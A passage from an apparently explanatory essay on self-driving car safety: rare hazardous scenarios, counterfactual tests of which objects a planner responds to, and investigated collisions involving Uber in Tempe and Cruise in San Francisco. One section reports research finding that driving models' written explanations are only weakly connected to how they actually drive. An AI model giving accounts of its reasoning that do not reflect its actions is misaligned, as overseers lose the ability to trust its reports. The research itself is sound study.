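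| Kinds of surprise | Miles between encounters with each kind | Miles between surprises at first | Share of kinds met in 200 million miles | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 1 million | 86% | 7.4 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | Almost certainly all | No surprises left |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1 million | 0.2% | 1.002 million |

With 10,000 kinds, the problem looks hopeless after the first hundred fixes, but a large fleet could work through all of them. With 100,000 kinds, the cars start out a thousand times safer and hardly improve. Real traffic probably contains both common and very rare kinds, so a company would make quick progress at first and slow down as the common kinds ran out. Fast early progress is therefore weak evidence of how safe its cars will eventually become.

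Some evidence suggests that human and autonomous driving behaviour has heavy tails. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a single formula, a shifted power law, fits both ordinary driving and rare, safety-critical behaviour, and that crash rates simulated with it were consistent with recorded ones. Under a power law, the probability of an event falls much more slowly as events become more extreme than it does under a bell curve. This gives Koopman's assumption some support, but only for extremes of familiar behaviour, such as a driver cutting in more sharply than any before. Koopman is also concerned with new kinds of situation, such as a stop sign on a T-shirt, which a formula for driving behaviour would not predict.

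The table also rests on optimistic assumptions about fixes. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that a software team corrects every mistake a robocar makes, and so makes the system safer. Koopman replies that retraining may fail. He cites a Wired article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour hard to correct, though he says the cause is still uncertain. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that any change to the software or to the cars' surroundings could make earlier experience a poor guide. Many of a fleet's 200 million miles may therefore have been driven by software it no longer uses, or on streets that have since changed.

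### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm that a car can cause even when nothing in it has broken. A detector that filters out the boy because he scores below its threshold is an example. The standard divides scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car would behave hazardously in them. In the school street, the four groups might look like this:

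| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | It stops for the crossing guard, as it did in tests. | Low sun blinds its cameras, as engineers have already found. |
| **Unknown to the developers** | It stops for a parent in a dinosaur suit, which no one had thought of testing. | It drives on while a worker is still holding up a stop sign, which no one had thought of testing. |

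Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. When they discover an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one. They can then change the software or restrict the car's operating conditions, for example by keeping it off certain streets when the sun is low.

They cannot do this for scenarios they haven't discovered, and the standard does not require a complete list of dangers. Developers must instead show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion, a limit they set beforehand, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, the company must keep monitoring the cars, including whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

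Developers can estimate how often new kinds of surprise will appear without knowing what they are, using a method that goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If most of the kinds a fleet has met have turned up only once, it has probably missed many others. Dividing the number of kinds met exactly once by the miles driven gives an estimate of how many new kinds the fleet will meet per mile. In Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing would turn up about 990 kinds exactly once, for an estimate of one new kind every 1.01 million miles. The company could therefore tell from its own records that its fixes had barely helped. The method works only if engineers notice the surprises and future traffic resembles past traffic.

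Showing that a risk is very low also takes a lot of driving. If hazardous events are independent and happen at a constant rate, a fleet needs about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 100 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues report that the method carmakers use for driver assistance would require more driving than is feasible at higher levels of automation. They found that none of the ways they reviewed to reduce the driving could fully replace road tests. A robotaxi company can collect more miles than a carmaker with a few prototypes, but collecting them in regular service exposes passengers and pedestrians to the unknown scenarios.

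### Driving without a complete list

Human drivers don't have a complete list either. Dennett points out that intelligent people often overlook obvious flaws in their plans. He suggests that they get by on remembered advice and frequent checks. This is a good reply to the claim that a self-driving car must anticipate everything, but it doesn't show that the car makes mistakes as rarely as people do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also objected that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how to decide what to leave out.

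According to Koopman, people faced with something new often notice that it doesn't feel right, and reduce the risk while they work out what to do. A car could similarly slow down for anything it didn't recognise. Suppose that every 1,000 miles it slows down for one dangerous surprise and twenty harmless ones. If each slowdown adds ten seconds, the total delay is three and a half minutes in about fifty hours of city driving. That is a small drawback, provided that the car slows gently enough for the traffic behind.

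A car can detect surprising events without a list of them. In Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo describes models that measure surprise by how strongly an event violates earlier expectations, and says that a car can use them while driving. Dennett had made the related point that a robot can be surprised only if it expected something else. The method therefore depends on how good the car's expectations are.

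Slowing down for unfamiliar objects also fails when the car makes a mistake without detecting anything unusual. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. If a car with this system missed a worker completely, it would detect no unfamiliar object to slow down for. A car could also mistake the worker's stop sign for an ordinary one, stop, and then drive on as it would at any junction. Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

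He thinks companies' use of remote assistance staff shows they have already accepted that software can't handle every rare case. Remote assistance works only if the car asks for help when it needs it and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to resolve it, and makes the right decision. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds or longer, which is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. A power cut could also make many cars ask for help at once.

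Software might also cope with new situations by generalising from broad training, which would greatly change Koopman's figures. If each fix for one kind of surprise also fixed 999 related kinds, his 100,000 kinds would form 100 families, and a car would meet each family once in 100 million miles. That matches his easier case, in which a billion miles of testing might be enough. A model that has learned from text and pictures what road workers do might treat a raised palm, a flag and a stop sign on a loose pole as one family.

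Engineers can also create such families by hand. Waymo (2016) described turning one scene into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations, for example by making a pedestrian taller or having her run out at a different angle. This covers only the variations that engineers think of. Waymo's current design relies partly on a model's general knowledge instead, through a slower vision-language component. The company's example of a burning vehicle shows what such knowledge could contribute, but not how often the model gets such scenes right.

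Written tests cannot settle this. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to language models as a text prompt. Whoever writes a prompt has already chosen which facts to mention, whereas a car has to select them from its sensor data. A more informative test would leave entire types of scene out of training and then measure how the car drives in them. This is difficult with a model trained on much of the internet, because testers can't easily be sure it has never seen similar scenes. They would also have to check the car's actions, since a model could correctly describe the worker's sign while the car drove past it.

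## Controlled tests of relevance estimation

A counterfactual test can show whether the boy with the football affects how the robotaxi drives past the school. If the robotaxi plans to slow to 15 miles an hour with the boy there and to stay at 25 without him, his presence caused it to slow. If the plans are identical, he had no effect on them, even if the software detected him and labelled him as a child. Nobody can replay a real street with one child missing, so researchers run these tests in simulators or on recorded data.

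### Removing one object at a time

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran counterfactual tests on more than 80,000 scenes from two towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their simulated car used PlanT 2.0, a neural network that plans a path and a speed. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had trained it on about 500,000 examples to imitate a rule-based driver. The simulator gives the network a map of the nearby roads and a correct list of objects instead of camera images, so the tests cover planning but not detection. The list also makes an object easy to remove, because the researchers only have to delete its entry.

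For each object o, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much its removal changed the planned speed (Δv, in metres per second). They also measured the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths (ADE, for average displacement error, in metres). They define the object's relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

and count the object as relevant if R is greater than 1. They take the larger of the two numbers because an object may affect only one of them. A slow car ahead on a single-lane road makes the car behind slow down without changing its path. If there is a free lane, the car behind may overtake at the same speed, and then only the path changes. If deleting the boy raises the planned speed from 15 to 25 miles an hour (4.5 metres per second) and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 2.2 and 0.2, so he is relevant.

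The figures 2.0 and 1.5 are noise floors. PlanT's plan changes slightly when the same objects are listed in a different order, although the order means nothing. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the level that 99% of them stay below. The floors seem to work, since no scene on a straight single-lane road had more than one relevant object. But they are so high that a van with an R of 0.9 counts as irrelevant, even though it makes the robotaxi slow down by 4 miles an hour. Shuffling the list can occasionally change the planner's speed by more than that, which is a weakness in the planner.

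### Reading relevance from attention weights

A counterfactual test needs a new plan for every object, which takes time, so many researchers have tried using the network's attention weights instead. PlanT is a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly mixes information between its inputs and outputs. An attention weight sets how much information flows from one input or output to another at a given step. PlanT has eight layers with eight sets of weights each, so 64 weights link every object to every point of the plan. If these weights showed which objects mattered, a car could identify those objects while driving, with almost no extra computation.

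Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of combining the 64 weights. "Last" averages only the eight weights in the final layer. "Sum" adds up all 64. "Rollout" multiplies the layers together, allowing for information that bypasses the attention step, so an object scores highly only if it receives attention in layer after layer. For each method, they then added up an object's scores over the points that determine the car's speed and path.

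To decide which objects were relevant, they ranked the objects by score and looked for a sharp drop. Starting from the top, they divided each score by the next one down, stopped at the first ratio above a threshold β, and counted every object above that drop as relevant. With scores of 30, 24, 8 and 7, the ratios are 1.25, 3 and 1.14. Only the top object counts as relevant if β is 1.1, but the top two do if β is 2. If no ratio exceeds β, no object counts as relevant, which happens more often when β is high.

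Recall is the share of relevant objects that a method finds, so low recall means many misses. Precision is the share of the objects it picks out that are relevant, so low precision means many false alarms. The table gives the results for Sum, with the removal test as the ground truth. The recall figures use a β of 1.1 and the precision figures use a β of 2, the best setting for each, so no single setting produces both sets of figures.

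| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall with one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall with two relevant objects | No such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision when Sum picks one object | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
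| Precision when Sum picks two | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

Last did worse than the other two on both measures at every setting. Rollout had better precision than Sum but missed more.

PlanT's attention tends to go to the car directly ahead, which probably explains both the high recall on simple roads and the low precision. The rule-based driver that PlanT learned from sets its speed by that car. On a straight single-lane road, nothing else is likely to matter, so a method that always picked the car ahead would rarely miss anything. But the car ahead often doesn't matter, for example when it is pulling away and the robotaxi would drive the same way without it. At one simulated intersection, Sum picked out a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the robotaxi's path.

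With two relevant objects, a recall of about 48% is roughly what one would expect from a method that usually finds one. In one scene, two slow cars blocked both lanes, and Sum found only the one in the robotaxi's own lane. The cut-off rule may explain some of these misses. With a β of 1.1, the method stops after the top object whenever its score is more than 10% above the next, so the network's weights might contain information about the other car that the rule discards. The result is strong evidence against this low-compute way of reading attention, at least for PlanT, but weaker evidence against attention weights in general.

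### Objects that mask each other

The removal test fails to identify objects that duplicate each other's effect, such as the guard's raised palm and stop sign. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe this flaw at a T-junction, where a car planning to turn left has to wait for two approaching cars. If a researcher removes either one, the turning car still has to wait for the other, so its plan doesn't change. The test therefore rates both approaching cars as irrelevant, although they are the only reason the turning car has to wait.

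Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. The car turns at once when the road is empty. It waits if either approaching car is added, so both are relevant.

Adding objects one at a time to an empty street can also fail, in the opposite case, when one object matters only because of another. Suppose the delivery van is blocking the robotaxi's lane and a car is approaching in the other lane, so the robotaxi has to wait behind the van. On an otherwise empty street, the robotaxi would stay in its own lane with or without the oncoming car, so this test rates the car as irrelevant. The removal test correctly rates it as relevant, because without the car the robotaxi could pass the van.

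| What is present | Junction with approaching cars A and B | Street with a parked van and an oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Turns left | Drives straight on |
| Only car A, or only the van | Waits | Steers around the van |
| Only car B, or only the oncoming car | Waits | Drives straight on |
| Both | Waits | Waits behind the van |

The removal test compares the bottom row with the two above it, and the adding test compares the top row with the two below it. Being sure of catching every such effect would require testing every combination of objects, and thirty objects have more than a billion combinations. Autoware, which Lusvarghi and colleagues used, takes about 160 milliseconds for each plan, so testing one scene this way would take over five years. Testing only single objects and pairs would take little more than a minute, and would be enough for both examples here. Lusvarghi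 and colleagues leave the objects' influence on one another to future work.

The flaw also affects the results on attention, because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez judged attention against the removal test. If two approaching cars masked each other and Sum picked out both, Sum would have been right, but the study would have counted two false alarms. Something similar could happen in a queue, where removing the nearest car leaves the next one in the way. Some of the low precision may therefore come from the removal test, though the published figures don't show how much.

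### A model that predicts relevance

Lusvarghi and colleagues wanted an estimate that a car could use while driving, so they trained a model to predict the result of the adding test. They first ran the test on 10,000 simulated scenarios at one T-junction, which had one lane in each direction, no traffic lights and a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Autoware's 5-second plan gives a position for every tenth of a second, 50 in all. They compared the plan on the empty road with the plan after adding object n:

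ADE = (1/50) × the sum, over the 50 moments, of the distance between the car's two planned positions

Braking affects this measure, as steering does, because a car that brakes falls behind its position in the original plan. In one example, another car turned left across the robotaxi's path, and the measure was 6.1 metres, about what steady braking at 1.4 metres per second squared would produce. When the other car stopped and gave way instead, the measure was zero.

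The model uses decision trees to predict this number from the object's position, speed, heading and expected path, and from the state of the robotaxi. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, or 27 milliseconds for thirty objects, whereas making thirty new plans would take almost 5 seconds. On scenarios that Lusvarghi and colleagues had held back from training, its root mean square error was 0.5 metres and its R² was 0.79, meaning it accounted for 79% of the variation in relevance. These figures imply that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.1 metres, roughly twice the model's error.

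For safety, however, the largest errors matter more than the average. If the model were perfect for 99 cars out of 100 and 5 metres out for the hundredth, its root mean square error would also be 0.5 metres, and the hundredth car might be the one that should make the robotaxi stop. The test scenarios came from the same junction as the training scenarios, and every object was a vehicle, so the results don't show how well the model would do in the school street. The simulator also gave the model each object's true path for the next ten seconds. On a real street, the model would have to rely on a forecast, and a forecast like the one behind Zoox's crash in Las Vegas would make a dangerous car look irrelevant.

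### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Researchers had already used planners to judge relevance when comparing object detectors. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler objected in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics* that standard scores penalise missing a distant car about as much as missing one that is braking just ahead. They trained a neural planner on more than 1.2 million vehicle paths from the nuScenes dataset. The planner divides the area around the car into 30-centimetre squares and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at each moment over about the next 4 seconds.

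They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the objects that a detector reports. Let p be the probability of a square in the run with the true objects, and q its probability in the run with the reported ones. The score is

PKL = the sum, over all moments and squares, of p × ln(p / q)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero if the detector's mistakes do not change the plan. In a simplified example with only two squares, suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of driving on when its input includes the boy, and the reverse when the detector misses him. PKL is then 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

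When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the data, PKL penalised the loss of close and fast ones more, while the dataset's standard score hardly changed. They then asked people recruited online which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 75 scenes chosen because PKL and the standard score disagreed, 79% of the 730 answers agreed with PKL. This suggests that PKL is the better of the two when they disagree, but not that it is right 79% of the time. Some raters may also have misunderstood the question, as their comments described the car running into things. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a false detection may not have been clear.

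PKL also doesn't measure whether a change of plan is dangerous. If the detector reports a boy who isn't there, the probabilities swap and the score is again 1.76, so an unnecessary stop gets the same score as driving at a child.

This weakness matters for two attempts to use relevance in the car itself. The first, *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024), discarded detections that its criticality score rated as unimportant, and used PKL to see whether the plan improved. For one lidar detector, the average PKL fell from 79 to 44. For a camera detector, it fell only from 4.10 to 4.08. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also tried keeping every highly critical object, however unsure the detector was. This made the lidar detector's average slightly worse, at 81, because it let in many objects that didn't exist. But in one scene it kept a bus that the detector had found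 and then discarded because its confidence was below 0.55, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one.

The follow-up study, Ceccarelli and Montecchi's *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, tested a compromise between the two rules on six detectors. A detection that looks critical needs a lower confidence score to count, and any other detection needs a higher one. With one set of plausible values, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.845. As with the braking rule, a car should respond to a less likely danger if the possible harm is greater. The compromise did worse than ordinary confidence thresholds in only 2 of 36 comparisons. Simply discarding unimportant objects had been less reliable. It had greatly improved three detectors' average results, but had made the worst case worse for some detectors.

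These gains are probably overstated. Ceccarelli and Montecchi used only ten scenes, because PKL is slow to compute, and they chose the best cut-offs on the same scenes they used to report the improvement. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. A boy who scored 0.35 would also fall below even the lower cut-off of 0.5.

### Planners that learn the wrong cues

All these tests show what a planner responds to, which may differ from what it should respond to. Planners that learn by imitation are especially prone to this mismatch because they learn which observations correlate with a driver's actions, but not which ones caused them.

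de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to brake from video of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very well from this light alone, so it may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake because the light is off. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians instead, and drives better with less information.

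As evidence that this happens in driving, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment that other researchers ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's own recent positions, and another did not. The first network better predicted the expert driver's actions in recordings it had not trained on. But when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio means little, but causal confusion would produce this combination of better prediction and worse driving.

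A network can easily come to rely on the car's recent movements because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. If a driver makes ten decisions a second and changes something once every ten seconds, a network that copies the previous action is right 99% of the time. It is wrong only when the driver changes something, such as when the boy runs out.

De Haan and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a form of counterfactual test. They trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the subset that mattered by letting the network drive with different subsets or by asking an expert what to do. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, so they searched selectively. The method worked in their experiments, but *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the experiments used simplified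 environments and that the researchers had deliberately added a misleading cue. In real traffic, engineers would first have to identify the misleading cues.

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for such cues in PlanT 2.0 by altering scenes one detail at a time. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if the site were in the car's own lane. When they removed the cones and left the large warning sign, it drove straight at the sign. Every construction site in training had included cones, so the network had never needed to learn to avoid solid objects in the lane.

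In another test, the car was waiting behind an obstacle while traffic approached in the other lane. The researchers turned the car slightly without changing anything else. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The rule-based driver had turned into the other lane only when it was clear, so the network had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign of a clear road. At that angle, a removal test would probably rate the oncoming cars as irrelevant, which would be correct as a description of the planner.

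These results show how spurious cues arise, but not how common they are in robotaxis. PlanT learned from a few kinds of simulated scene, and Gerstenecker and colleagues say that some of its failures may be specific to CARLA. On the simulator's long test routes, PlanT scored 28.6, compared with about 62 for the rule-based driver it imitated. Commercial fleets train on far more varied data, which should stop them relying on crude cues such as the cones. They could still rely on a cue that is almost always right, such as the crossing guard's bright vest.

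A planner's explanation of itself may not show what it responds to. Some newer models write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they plan a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models by changing the sentence but not the video. In some cases they reversed its meaning, so the model had to continue from a statement that the way was clear. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, since any change of words might alter the plan a little. The remaining change in the path was small compared with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

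A blank camera is an extreme comparison because it removes the road as well as the pedestrian. Even so, a model that relied on its stated reason should react strongly when "stop" is changed to "go" in that reason. Manalu and colleagues also took objects that the models had named as their reasons, erased them from the video, filled in the background realistically, and reran the models. They conclude from both kinds of test that the explanations are only weakly connected to the driving. An engineer who read that a robotaxi had slowed down for the boy would therefore still have to erase him from the video and rerun the model to check whether he was the reason.

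### Hazards that the planner ignores

Removing a pedestrian from the scene cannot show that the planner was wrong to ignore him. PlanT 2.0 receives pedestrians only while they are moving. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out standing ones because the simulated pedestrians wait for the car to come closer before they cross, and a car that waited for them would never move. A boy standing at the kerb is therefore missing from the planner's input. Deleting him from the scene leaves the plan unchanged, so the test rates him as irrelevant. The result would be the same for a planner that received him but had learned to give him no weight.

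Every measure based on the planner's response has this limit. PKL would not penalise a detector for missing standing children if they didn't affect its planner's output. The T-junction model gives everything behind the robotaxi a relevance of zero, because Autoware's plan at the junction doesn't depend on it. Yet the motorcycle that hit Zoox's test vehicle in San Francisco came from behind, and a planner that accounted for it might have braked less sharply.

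The limit becomes more serious if a car uses such a measure to decide which objects to process. Engineers might train a relevance model on a planner that ignores standing children, then install the model as a filter to save computing time. If they later improved the planner, the filter could still remove standing children from the data the new planner receives.

People can label relevant objects without consulting a planner, and would almost certainly label the boy, but they also label objects that make no difference to the self-driving car. Lusvarghi and colleagues give the example of another car that has stopped at the junction to give way. It has no effect on Autoware's plan, so they treat it as an error that people labelled a car in this position as relevant in an existing dataset. But the planner had information from the simulator that the car would stay where it was, and a person looking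 at the scene couldn't know that. A cautious driver would watch the car, and a test based on everything it could physically do would also count it as relevant.

This difference may also explain why earlier studies found attention more reliable. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez mention a study that compared PlanT's attention with human labels and got good results. If people tend to label the car directly ahead as important, and attention tends to go to the same car, the two will agree even when that car has no effect on the plan. Human labels are also expensive, and people may disagree about how likely a danger must be to count as important.

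A third approach calculates where the car and each object could go, rather than using the planner's response or a person's opinion. Hammod (2023), in *Determining Spatial Relevancy of Objects for Improved Development of Multi-Object Tracking*, applied it to data from the self-driving company Argo AI, allowing for road users who break the rules. On average, only about 11% of the observed objects could affect the car, which would be about three of the thirty in the school street. Storms and colleagues also used possible movements, but could exclude only 10% of objects. The two studies used different data and different assumptions about how people move, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how many objects a car can safely ignore. But either method could count a standing boy as relevant when the planner ignores him.

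Comparing the methods is most useful where they disagree. If people label the boy as relevant but removing him doesn't change how the robotaxi drives, engineers should check whether the planner is ignoring a hazard. If removing a tree that people labelled irrelevant makes the robotaxi speed up, the planner may have learned a spurious cue. The comparison can't reveal a hazard that both the planner and the labellers overlook. In a simulator, engineers can make the boy run into the road and see whether the robotaxi hits him. A collision would reveal the failure even if the planner and the labellers had both treated him as irrelevant, but engineers can only test hazards they think to put in the scene.

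## Investigated collisions with pedestrians

In a real crash, driving software encounters a hazard that no tester chose, and the crash often leaves a detailed record. Investigators or the companies involved have published enough of that record for three collisions in Arizona and California that an outsider can look for the mistake.

### Tempe, March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

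The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast, but not in the SUV's path |
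| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
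| 1.2 | Bicycle | Is fully in the SUV's path |

The radar first detected her in good time, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the SUV was travelling at 44 mph. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had only a single position, which gives no direction of travel. It then relied on how that kind of object usually moves. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually follows the lane, so whenever one of those labels lasted long enough, the software forecast that she would travel alongside the SUV. It had no usual behaviour for an unknown object, so it forecast that the object would stay where it was.

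Judging by the road's dimensions, she covered roughly 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, which is a brisk walk. If the software had kept her past positions, it could have extended her path in a straight line, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi's score does, and found that she would cross the SUV's lane, all without classifying her. Instead, 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

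By default, Uber's software did not predict that pedestrians would cross the road outside a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was more than 100 metres away. The software could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movements, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, so a brief correct classification would not have helped.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of collision. It then waited for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or applying the brakes very suddenly. The delay was meant to let the software check that the hazard was real and to give the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false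 alarms could make the SUV brake violently and unnecessarily.

After that one second, Uber allowed the software to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. In setting the action threshold, Uber had assigned no value to a less severe impact. Hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

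Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. But Uber had also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared per second. With that limit, the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and quadrupled the build-up limit.

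Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In a simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This supports the NTSB's account of the mechanism, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the result can't show which change mattered most.

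The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, the factory system slowed the SUV enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph.

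The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond.

That estimate seems too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at constant speed. Police found that the SUV could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on the road surface in Tempe. At that rate, if the brakes acted at once, full braking could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped the SUV in time. An attentive operator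 would therefore have had about a second more to start braking than the NTSB allowed, which strengthens its conclusion.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture for the crash. The company had no safety division, and five months earlier it had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although people are known to be poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Other factors the NTSB listed were the woman's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

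Uber had reason to expect people to cross Mill Avenue away from a crosswalk. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber even trained operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road. Jaywalking was therefore a known hazardous scenario in the terms of ISO 21448, but Uber had not prepared its software for it.

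### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi. It belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed their findings with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the firms' timelines and criticised some of their conclusions.

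The woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The software correctly predicted that she would cross the robotaxi's lane before it arrived, and the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By this time the software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked those forecasts only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, and neither of them crossed it. The Nissan was relevant because it was about to hit the woman, and a program that considers each road user separately in relation to the robotaxi can't represent that.

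The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi kept going at about 18 mph. Its software lost track of her within a second and afterwards identified her only intermittently. She landed in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Half a second after she landed, the software commanded the car to brake and steer because it had detected something in the lane. The robotaxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her.

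Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had begun to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Computers can't respond instantly, so the software would have had to react to something earlier, such as the Nissan hitting her, which it had 2.1 seconds to do. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

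Exponent also judges that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumes that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Like the NTSB's estimate in Tempe, this calculation mistakenly ignores that a car covers less ground as it brakes. By Exponent's own figure for the last moment to brake, a driver who responded to the Nissan's impact within 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time. That is near the fast end of Exponent's range, so its judgment is probably still right for most drivers. But it is a poor defence of the robotaxi, because companies claim that responding faster than people is one of their software's main advantages.

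### How the robotaxi came to drag her

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay put after some collisions, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a side impact. The software distinguished between these collisions using its last estimate of the other object's position. That estimate was wrong, partly because the robotaxi's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area just in front of the bumper, so the software incorrectly classified the collision as a side impact.

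The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move to pull over. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, and the software judged that the car still had to go farther. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

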